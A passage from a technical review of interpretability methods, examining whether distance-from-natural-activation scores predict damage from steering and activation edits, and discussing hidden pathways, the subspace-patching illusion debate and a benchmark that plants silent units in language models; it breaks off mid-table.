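Grant and colleagues first tried this with Boundless DAS on a price-tagging task. Few prompts in the dataset had exactly the concept values they needed, so they generated new prompts to supply the targets. At small values of ε, the earth mover's distance fell and the edits stayed as accurate as before.

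An average is a risky target because the squared distance is smallest when every edited state equals the average, as in the example where every state is at the mean. Subspace swaps limit this risk because the swapped values still come from varied natural states. An edit that can move states freely would need a check on variety, such as recall. *LinEAS* (2025) avoids a single target by comparing sets of states during training. It fits steering edits by minimizing the sum of one-dimensional earth mover's distances, one per coordinate, between the edited states and states from the desired prompts. This preserves variety within each coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates.

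Grant and colleagues then used artificial hidden states to test a version of their loss that compares only the concept directions. The ten classes lay on a grid, with two values of one feature and five of another. They added noise to both features, appended 16 coordinates of pure noise, and trained a small network to identify the class. They then learned the subspaces with either the output objective or the new loss alone. They measured accuracy as the share of edits that produced the intended class.

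| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 99.7% ± 0.1 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 99.88% ± 0.05 |

The improvement is probably smaller than these distances suggest. The paper's formula averages plain distances, but its stated software settings use squared distances, which the software also halves, according to a comment in PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss*. If those settings apply here, the typical displacement fell by roughly half, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate, which is unsurprising because neighbouring classes are at least 1 unit apart.

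The noise settings also contain an error. The paper lists a variance of 0.01 for each feature and a covariance of 0.2 between them, but features with those variances cannot have a covariance above 0.01. The published code is a better source for the values when repeating the experiment.

Lower divergence doesn't guarantee a sound edit. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, as do Liu and Chen.

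### Distance and accuracy on held-out classes

To test whether divergence matters in practice, Grant and colleagues chose two groups of four classes from the grid, one closely spaced and one more spread out. They trained a network and learned a subspace on one group, then tested the subspace on the other. Subspaces learned with the new loss transferred better than those learned from outputs alone.

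They also fitted a line to 30 training runs, which covered two groups, five random seeds and three objectives (output, new loss and both together):

accuracy on held-out classes ≈ 0.989 − 0.342 × earth mover's distance in training

The distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.73), but the slope is modest. The predicted gain from a reduction of 0.025, the gap between the two methods in the previous table, is less than one percentage point. The regression's standard error implies that distances across the 30 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the fit depends on differences much larger than 0.025.

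The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than 30 independent experiments, because they reuse the same two groups of classes and the choice of objective could affect both distance and accuracy. For example, the new loss might improve transfer by finding the correct feature directions, and lower divergence only as a by-product. A correlation among runs with the same objective would be more convincing. The errors around the line are skewed by a long tail of unexpectedly low accuracies, so the reported p-value below 0.001 is unreliable.

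The design also makes transfer easier, because both groups of classes vary along the same two features. A language model may represent a concept differently on new prompts, and nobody knows the true feature directions in advance. When two learned subspaces are equally accurate, the result gives researchers a reason to prefer the less divergent one and to test both on new classes. It does not provide a safe cut-off for earth mover's distance or a way to predict whether a particular edit will fail.

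## Does a distance score predict damage to the output?

Grant and colleagues' regression links distance to accuracy across whole training runs, but someone editing a hidden state wants to know whether that particular edit will damage the output. A distance score helps with that only if it predicts damage better than simpler information, especially the size of the edit.

### Measures of damage

The KL divergence between the network's output probabilities without the edit (p) and with it (q) is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It takes little compute, but it counts the intended change as damage. Correcting an X-ray classifier's output from 90% "fracture" to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.76, even if the edit does nothing else. One remedy is to measure the divergence on inputs that the edit should not affect. With a language model, both runs should also be given the same text, because two generated texts soon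 differ and their later probabilities are no longer comparable.

Perplexity measures how surprising the edited model's text is to the unedited model. For a text with tokens y₁, …, y_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity. Text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low even though the output has obviously failed. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to rate the text's coherence, usually from 0 to 100. A fourth measure is accuracy on control concepts that the edit should not affect. For example, an edit that removes information about a person's gender should not make the person's profession harder to read from the hidden state.

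These measures can disagree badly. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". As steering strength grew, judged coherence collapsed, but accuracy on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence. Instruction-following scores fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. Exam scores probably stayed stable because a multiple-choice answer takes very few tokens, whereas in a long answer each steered token influences the next.

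Coherence ratings also need a careful definition. In that study, they covered hallucinations and confusion as well as clarity, so the "hallucination" persona's rating may have dropped partly because that persona is meant to hallucinate.

The outcome measure should also be independent of the edit's target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, steered a protein model towards soluble proteins. At high steering strength, the model produced a chain of one repeated amino acid. The classifier that defined the steering target gave this chain a 0.99 probability of being soluble, but a separate structure predictor's confidence in its predicted fold was only 0.35.

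### A test at matched strength

Stronger edits usually move a state further and do more damage, so almost any distance score will correlate with damage when the data include several strengths. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) shows how closely distance can follow strength, using three quick checks on edits to a network that plans routes through 100 stops. At strengths of 3, 5 and 10, the edit was 0.151, 0.250 and 0.495 times as long as the original state, about 0.05 per unit of strength. The cosine fell from 0.987 to 0.896, and the norm ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.16. Over this range, all three measures add little information beyond the strength of the edit.

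The following numbers are invented. They describe four edits at each of three strengths.

| Strength | Distance scores of the four edits | KL divergence, in the same order | Correlation within this strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19, 19, 21, 21 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 31, 29, 31, 29 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 0 |
| All twelve edits | | | 0.95 |

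The distance score has a pooled correlation of 0.95 with damage to the output, but edit strength alone has a correlation of 0.96. Among edits of the same strength, the distance score does not predict which ones do more damage.

A fair test therefore has three steps:

1. Apply many edits, with different directions and prompts, and group them by size or by their effect on the target concept.
2. Within each group, calculate the rank correlation between the score and the damage.
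3. On some of the prompts, fit one model that predicts damage from edit size alone and another that also uses the score. Compare their errors on the remaining prompts.

Comparing edits of equal size is different from comparing edits of equal effect. If two edits are the same size but one barely changes the target concept, that one may do less damage simply because it has less effect overall. For someone who needs a certain effect, it is more useful to compare edits that achieve it.

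As with nearest-neighbour distance, the score should be the change from the unedited state. Scores vary less among edits of the same strength than across strengths, so a weak correlation may reflect noise, and the test needs enough edits to give a narrow confidence interval. A zero correlation within each strength does not prove that distance is harmless, because stronger edits might do their damage by increasing distance. The score would then measure the cause of the damage but add no information beyond the strength.

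Predicting damage also differs from predicting whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better on datasets where the two classes are well separated. It measures separation with d′, the gap between the class means divided by the spread within the classes, along the line that joins the means. Across 36 datasets, d′ correlated significantly with three measures of steering success. A steering vector that spans the gap is d′ standard deviations long, so the edits most likely to work may also move hidden states farthest from the class where they start.

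### Curves fitted across strengths

Xu and colleagues explain the harm from steering by distance from the activation manifold. For each question they have one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If L₊ and L₋ are the model's losses on the two answers, then

preference = L₋ − L₊

utility = log( u / (1 − u) ), where u = e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)

Preference is how strongly the model favours the concept, and utility is the log-odds that it gives either of the two answers. Making a third answer more likely therefore lowers utility, even if that answer is just as good.

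As the strength m moves away from zero, preference at first changes in a straight line and later levels off, while utility falls from a peak near zero. Xu and colleagues describe both curves with a validity factor:

D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)² / s )^(−r)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered line meets the manifold, s sets how far the state can move before validity falls much, and r sets how steeply it then falls. All three have separate values for positive and negative m. The fitted curves are

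preference = (a·m + b) · D(m) + c

utility = b′ · D(m) + c′

The fits were very good in tests of seven editing methods on three datasets and two models. The R² for utility was at least 0.96 in all 42 cases, and the R² for preference was at least 0.83 and usually above 0.95.

However, Xu and colleagues assumed the distance rather than measuring it. D depends only on m, and they infer m₀ from the outcome curve instead of locating the manifold among natural states. The utility curve also has eight adjustable parameters, enough to fit most curves with a single peak. It would fit just as well if the harm came from anything else that grows with strength. The paper also assumes that validity falls as m moves away from zero, but if m₀ is positive, the formula makes validity rise until m reaches m₀ and gives the unedited state less than full validity.

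In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured how far steering moved hidden states. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. For the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded the length of the edit, the displacement along the steering direction in standard deviations, and the cross-entropy of the text. They computed the cross-entropy with the unsteered model, using a benign system prompt in place of the malicious one.

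With a fixed steering vector, both measures of displacement rose as the strength increased. Cross-entropy also rose at high strengths in the honesty task, but in the compassion task it was lowest near the strength that worked best, not at zero. The unsteered model obeys the malicious prompt and gives answers that a well-behaved model would be unlikely to write. Moderate steering therefore made the output more ordinary while moving the hidden states further from where they started. If the unedited output is bad, a distance score can rise while a damage score falls.

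Two other methods in the study change only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a probe's decision boundary. In the honesty task, their displacement was about a third of the fixed vector's, but coherence at the chosen settings was almost the same (87 and 89, against 89 for the fixed vector). In the compassion task, their displacement was orders of magnitude smaller and coherence was somewhat better (91 and 95, against 87). The methods were not matched for strength of effect, since their honesty scores ranged from 62 to 77. The fixed vector did more harm on general benchmarks, but it also edited every token, so distance may not be the reason.

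### Comparisons at equal size or effect

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* comes closer to a matched design. The method in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) turns a state until it has the desired component along a concept direction s. In a follow-up test, the rest of the state is tilted by an angle δ:

h′ = ‖h‖ · ( γ·s + √(1 − γ²) · (cos δ · v + sin δ · q) )

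Here γ is the cosine between the edited state and s, v is the direction of the rest of the original state, and q is a direction at right angles to both s and v. Changing δ doesn't affect the state's length or its concept score. For a given δ, the length of the edit is the same for every choice of q.

Tilting made the model's behaviour worse, and the harm depended on the direction q. Perplexity rose least for random directions and most for principal components, with directions from other datasets in between. This may be because the network relies on the directions in which natural states vary and largely ignores the others. Edit size therefore doesn't fully predict the damage, but Mahalanobis distance might be an even worse predictor. A tilt along a leading principal component usually adds less to the Mahalanobis distance than an equal tilt in a random direction, so if the test used leading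 components, the score would rank the kinds of direction in the wrong order.

#### Curved and straight paths

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead gives its straight and curved paths the same endpoints. Each path runs from one class mean to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps. At each step, the paper measures the Bhattacharyya distance −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) between the output probabilities p and the nearest point q on a curve fitted to natural outputs. The table shows this distance accumulated along the path, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

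| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path gave more natural outputs than the straight path, by a factor of 2.8 on average. Edit size can't explain this, because the straight path requires smaller edits. Between opposite points on a circle of radius 1, the straight path's midpoint is 1 away from the start, while the arc's midpoint is 1.41 away.

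Oozeer and colleagues' later comparison found almost no difference between straight and curved paths on the same four tasks, so the curved path's advantage may depend on details of the set-up. The earlier experiment also supports only one kind of distance. Gupta and colleagues found no natural states in the arcs between weekdays, so nearest-neighbour distance would flag much of the curved path too, even though its outputs were fairly natural.

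#### Concept erasure

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, state the matched-effect question as a hypothesis: among edits with the same effect on a target concept, those that stay on the activation manifold do less damage to other concepts. Their method removes a concept from hidden states in small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to read the concept, and find the direction û in which the state most affects the probe's prediction.
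2. Find the state's nearest natural neighbours and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of û that lies along these directions, with more weight on those where the neighbours vary most, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Subtract part of the state's component in this direction: h′ = h − λ·(h · û)·û. Choose λ so that the step is no longer than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
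4. Repeat, and retrain the probe every eight rounds, because a new probe may find traces of the concept that the old one missed.

The main test covered 39 settings, pairing each of 13 language models with each of three concepts. In each setting, the researchers limited how much accuracy could be lost on a control concept and chose the step that best removed the target concept within that limit. They then trained a new probe to recover the target concept. The table compares MANCE++, a version that starts with two simpler erasure steps, with an unconstrained version that isn't restricted to local directions. Leakage is the new probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

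| Permitted loss of control accuracy (points) | Leakage, MANCE++ | Settings within budget | Leakage, unconstrained | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 33 | 5.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 37 | 9.8 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 38 | 10.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 39 | 9.8 | 33 |

The gap is large, but local directions may not be the only cause. The unconstrained version also drops the limit on step length and fixes λ at 29.31, its average in MANCE++. The length of a step is λ·|h · û|, so using the same average λ does not make the two versions comparable in step size, although Avitan and colleagues consider them so. In MANCE++, λ is large mainly where h · û is small. With λ fixed at 29.31, an h · û of 0.1 gives a step of length 2.9, and an h · û of 1 gives a step of length 29. Some of the unconstrained edits may therefore have done damage just because they were too long. Testing a version with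 the same length limit as MANCE++ but no restriction on direction would separate the two explanations.

The study also measures damage with probes and doesn't run the rest of the network on the edited states. It supports the idea that edits along local directions preserve more information, but it doesn't test whether a distance score predicts a worse output.

#### Strength limited by Mahalanobis distance

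Vogels and colleagues use the distance to set the steering strength, moving each token as far as possible without exceeding the 95th percentile of Mahalanobis distance from the target class. They compared this method with two fixed strengths and with MERA, which sets the strength from a probe's output and does not limit the distance. The steering score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects or, when negative, the share of good answers that it spoils. The table gives average results on the open-ended tasks across six models for three of these methods.

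| Method | Steering score, refusal | Perplexity, refusal | Steering score, other two tasks | Perplexity, other two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |

The distance limit was the only method that did well throughout, but its whole advantage over MERA comes from the refusal task, where MERA's text often collapsed into fragments. A fixed strength of 1 avoided that collapse equally well. Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive strength, and MERA's average strength on this task in Gemma-2-2B was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the distance limit.

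The results therefore support adapting the strength, but they don't show that distance is the right guide. A simple control would keep the strengths that the method chose and shuffle them among tokens. If the text stayed just as fluent, the benefit would come from the average strength rather than the distances. The study's tests of looser and tighter limits don't settle this either, because it reports only how well steering worked, which was slightly better with looser limits. Luo and colleagues' denoising correction gave more fluent text at equal concept strength, but they didn't measure distance, so their result doesn't show whether distance predicts fluency.

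#### Proteins at a fixed strength

In the protein study, Zhang and colleagues scored each protein by the average squared Mahalanobis distance over its positions, ignoring correlations between the 1,280 coordinates. As steering grew stronger, this score fell from 1,226 to 642, close to the 604 measured for random amino-acid sequences, and the structure predictor's confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.32. The harmful edits moved the states towards the mean, so a check that flags only large distances would have missed the problem. Comparing norms at the edited site would not have revealed it either, because the steering method restores each state's original length.

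They then held the strength at 0.5, generated 128 proteins for each of two target properties, and kept only those with a score of at least 1,229.

| Target property | Share kept | Structural confidence, all proteins | Structural confidence, kept proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 16% | 0.401 | 0.647 |
| Heat stability | 20% | 0.446 | 0.633 |

For solubility, these figures imply that the rejected proteins had an average confidence of about 0.35. Both improvements were well beyond sampling error, so the score provides information about damage that strength does not.

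However, Zhang and colleagues run the finished protein through the model again and score the resulting hidden states, so this is a check on the output rather than on the edited states themselves. Some proteins may also score low for reasons unrelated to steering. The average unsteered protein scores 1,226, just under the cut-off, so the filter probably rejects about half of unsteered proteins too. Subtracting the score of an unsteered protein generated from the same starting sequence would give a cleaner test.

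### Stable regions and sudden changes

A distance score may also predict poorly because the output does not change smoothly as a state moves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and moved the last token's state after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 equal steps. At each step, they measured how far the final layer's state was from its original value. That distance changed at a roughly steady rate when the prompts were similar, but when they were dissimilar it hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again.

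The researchers concluded that the space of hidden states contains stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, separated by sharp boundaries. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump in the output at a boundary was steeper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. The jump was less steep but still present when the researchers edited the hidden state after the seventh layer. The study covered only OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

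Suppose the output changes at a boundary halfway between two states. Extending an edit from 10% to 40% of the way quadruples its length but has little effect, while extending it from 45% to 55% crosses the boundary and changes the output completely. The effect depends on the distance to the boundary, which a comparison with natural states does not measure.

Two edits of equal length can also have very different effects depending on their direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned early hidden states towards chosen directions without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. Measured by KL divergence, the response reached levels up to about 70 times as high in the most responsive directions as in the least responsive ones.

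They also tested whether a network responds more to meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. Let α₁ and α₂ be the threshold angles for two directions, and α the threshold angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fitted

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

After adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity, a mixture needs no larger a push than the pure directions if p is 2, but needs a larger one if p is above 2. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that contrast two concepts, 2.28 for SAE features, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for principal components, random directions and differences between randomly paired states. For concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts.

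The difference is consistent but small. With p at 2.4, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone. The shape of the response matters more for distance scores than this 6% does, because squared Mahalanobis distance is quadratic in the state. That corresponds to p = 2, so no covariance matrix can fully reproduce a response with a higher p.

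Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, in which the network suppresses accidental mixtures and preserves real features. They acknowledge that the network may instead pull any state slightly off the activation manifold back towards it. Under either explanation, departures below some threshold would do little harm. Plotting damage against the score would reveal such a threshold, which a single correlation could hide.

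### Several scores on the same edits

No published study appears to compare how well several families of score predict damage from the same edits at a matched strength. The protein study comes closest, comparing two scores. Over 4,400 sequences, the simple Mahalanobis score and the likelihood from a normalising flow had a rank correlation of 0.82. But the correlation varied between steering settings, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the two scores would not always select the same proteins. They did not test which score better predicts a poor structure. The flow took about 3 seconds per sequence and the Mahalanobis score 34 milliseconds, so the flow would have to predict damage noticeably better to be worth the extra time.

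Comparing the scores directly would take little extra computation. Researchers who have already stored the edited states and measured the damage can calculate every score on the same data, then repeat the matched-strength test for each.

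## Can a distance score expose a right answer reached by the wrong route?

A faulty edit is easy to notice when it garbles the model's output, but harder to notice when it produces the output the researcher hoped for. Suppose a researcher edits a hidden state, sees the model's answer change from "he" to "she", and concludes that the model represents gender along the edited direction. That conclusion is wrong if the edit worked only by activating a computation that ordinary inputs never use.

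Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active after an edit and affects the output. An edit that gives the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway is a wrong-mechanism success. A distance score is an unreliable way to detect hidden pathways, even though natural states don't activate them, because a very unusual state may activate none and a slightly unusual state may activate one.

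### Changes that the network ignores

Grant and colleagues extend the earlier example of a vector n with Wn = 0, which a layer with weights W ignores, to any later computation ψ and any set X of hidden states:

N(ψ, X) = all vectors v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every x in X

If ψ is the whole of the remaining network, such a null-space change leaves the output the same, however unusual it makes the state.

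The later layers don't have to be linear for this to happen. Suppose they respond only to the sign of one coordinate. On natural inputs, that coordinate is near 5 when another concept is present and near 1 when it is absent. Patching a 1 into a state where the concept is present creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same. Mahalanobis distance increases sharply when a correlation is broken in this way.

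Liu and Chen measured how often null-space changes cause false alarms. They trained a small network to recognise ten classes, planted hidden pathways in it, and set each score's cut-off to catch 90% of the edits that relied on those pathways. At these cut-offs, nearest-neighbour distance also flagged 94.8% of harmless null-space changes, the local principal-component residual flagged 93.2%, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 99.6%. All three flagged harmless changes more often than harmful ones. But tests that follow the edit into later layers raised far fewer false alarms. The exact rates depend on the length of the null-space changes, which the experimenter chooses.

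### A circuit with four numbers

Grant and colleagues give a small example in which one edit uses a hidden pathway and another does not. The hidden state has four coordinates, and the next layer has three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.5·h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and answers "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the edit that should turn B into A adds the difference, δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

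| State | Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to class A. The edit to B₂ gives the three units exactly the values they have for A₁, so the rest of the computation runs as it would on a natural input. The edit to B₁ works only because it activates unit 3, which no natural state activates. The edited B₁ state has a total of 0.5, the same as A₂, so the problem can't be detected from the output.

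Distance doesn't reveal the wrong route either. Both edited states are about 0.87 from the nearest natural state. They differ only in the sign of h₄, which is zero in both class A states, so all the usual measures put them equally far from class A. If we pool the classes and leave out h₃, which is always 1, all six states in the table have a Mahalanobis distance of exactly √3 from the mean of the four natural states, so the score doesn't even separate edited states from natural ones.

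Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the nearest mixture of class A states. After this projection, the edit to B₁ no longer changes the answer, which they take as confirmation that the edit relied on a hidden pathway. But the edit to B₂ fails the same check. Both edited states project to the mean of class A, where the total is zero, so the network doesn't assign even this mean to class A. Anyone using a projection check should first confirm that the network answers correctly on mixtures of natural states.

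### Changes that appear only in another context

Hidden pathways can also cause dormant changes, which have no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests but alter the output in others. Grant and colleagues illustrate this by adding a context value c and a final layer to the same circuit:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5·unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest value, and the earlier letter wins a tie. For the edited B₁, A is 0.25 and C is c − 0.5, so the answer is A up to c = 0.75 and C beyond that. On natural states unit 3 is zero, and C can win only when c is above 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit produces an answer that no natural state would give. The paper puts the upper end at 1, which is safe but lower than necessary. The edited B₂ has no such range. A researcher who tests only c = 0 would see two equally successful edits, and the distance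 scores wouldn't help, because the edited state is the same in every context.

Researchers can't test every context, but they can vary the part of the later computation that should respond to the edit. Shih and colleagues did this with a Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They edited the hidden state at a written token to represent a different state and left the visible text unchanged. If the model treats the edit as a new state, it should apply the next move to that state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits in other directions. Changing the next move also changed the answer as the rules required.

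A steering vector gave the intended next state on 64% of new examples in the first version of the task, but it changed the hidden state very differently from the direct edit. It was 2.19 times as long, and only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used. Here edit size does point to the method whose route is in doubt, but it doesn't prove that the route is wrong. As Shih and colleagues acknowledge, later layers might convert the steering vector into the same internal state.

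A similar test changes another component of the network instead of the input. Researchers who patch one attention head often assume that its effect would be the same if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tests this assumption by measuring the later head's effect twice, with the earlier head unchanged and with it changed. It uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size.

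That is reassuring for one pair of heads, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. Ordinary patching would probably have missed a larger change. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching two sites together made the interaction they predicted between them over ten times more visible, in mean square, than patching one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a related problem in the same GPT-2 circuit. The effect that patching attributes to one component depends partly on the states of others, so patching can hide or exaggerate a component's importance.

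How much these departures matter depends on what the edit is for. A developer who only wants a model to write "she" may not mind if a hidden pathway produces the word, but should worry about dormant changes, because users will supply untested contexts. A researcher who claims the edited direction is part of the model's own mechanism is wrong if the answer came from a hidden pathway, even if the answer is correct in every context. Null-space changes can also undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, since they may alter that layer and cancel out only later. Grant and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of departures is harmless for every claim. A distance score depends only on the state and the reference set, so it is the same whatever the claim.

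### The subspace-patching illusion

The best-known example of a hidden pathway comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They consider patches that replace a hidden state's value along a single direction v. For such a patch to change the answer, v must take different values on the two inputs, and moving along v must be able to affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts:

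v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Activations along the disconnected part of v differ between the inputs, but this part lies in the null space of the later layers. Activations along the dormant part can affect the output but hardly vary on natural inputs. Patching along v shifts the state along both parts by half the difference between the inputs along the disconnected part, which activates the dormant part.

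Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can produce the right output by the wrong route, using a network that copies a number x to its output. The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, though h₃ hasn't changed.

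In this example, a distance score ranks the two patches in the wrong order. Natural states lie on the line (t, 0, t). The patch along the misleading direction is 2.45 from that line. The patch to h₃ is further away, at 2.83, because it breaks the natural match between h₁ and h₃.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Kadu and colleagues. They learned one direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching along either direction was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, as if the names had appeared in the other order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

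| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole hidden state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappears without the null-space part, which does nothing by itself. The last row is more persuasive. Replacing the block's entire hidden state with the natural one from the other prompt slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, so the patch along one direction achieved something that the block's natural states do not. The residual stream shows no such conflict. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so "null space" means the directions ignored by three heads known to use the order of the names.)

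Such directions may be common. Makelov and colleagues found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what a block has learned. They also found misleading directions for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, where patches could change the city the model gave for a landmark. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

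### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural states usually vary partly within the null space of later layers, so a direction that the network uses may also have a null-space part. To show this, they remove the null-space part from h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the copying network. Patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also label h₃ an illusion.

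This calculation depends on how the remainder is scaled. Makelov and colleagues scale a direction to length 1 before patching, which makes the output 5. Wu and colleagues mention the scaling in a footnote but wrongly say that it would make the apparent illusion larger. The test fails in this network either way. Without scaling, h₃ keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading direction keeps 40%, while with scaling both keep all of it. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the null-space part turns any other direction into that one. The test is more meaningful in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block writes to 768 coordinates.

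Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Patching along the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half still matters. In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction learned this way may only force one particular answer.

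The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Both found a direction for the order of the names in the residual stream at the same layer. Patching along it changed the answer in 75% of cases in one study and 70% in the other. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the copying network are arbitrary, because rotating its hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They call the feed-forward direction misleading because other evidence suggests that GPT-2 barely uses that block for this task. Neither group can prove its case, since nobody fully knows how GPT-2 does the task.

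### Pathways planted in language models

Liu and Chen's benchmark, from September 2026, gets around this by planting hidden pathways in trained models, so that the researchers know which edits rely on them. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit sits two or four layers after the edited site and computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's feed-forward block at the final token and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all the benchmark prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an edit that pushes u · x past b switches it on.

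Each model receives 24 such units at a time. Half respond to directions in which natural states vary a lot, and the other half to directions in which those states hardly vary. The four families of pathway differ in what the units do once active.

| Family | Effect of the active units |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units push the output directly towards one of the answers or a random word |
| Hijack | They drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
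| Distributed | They spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons |
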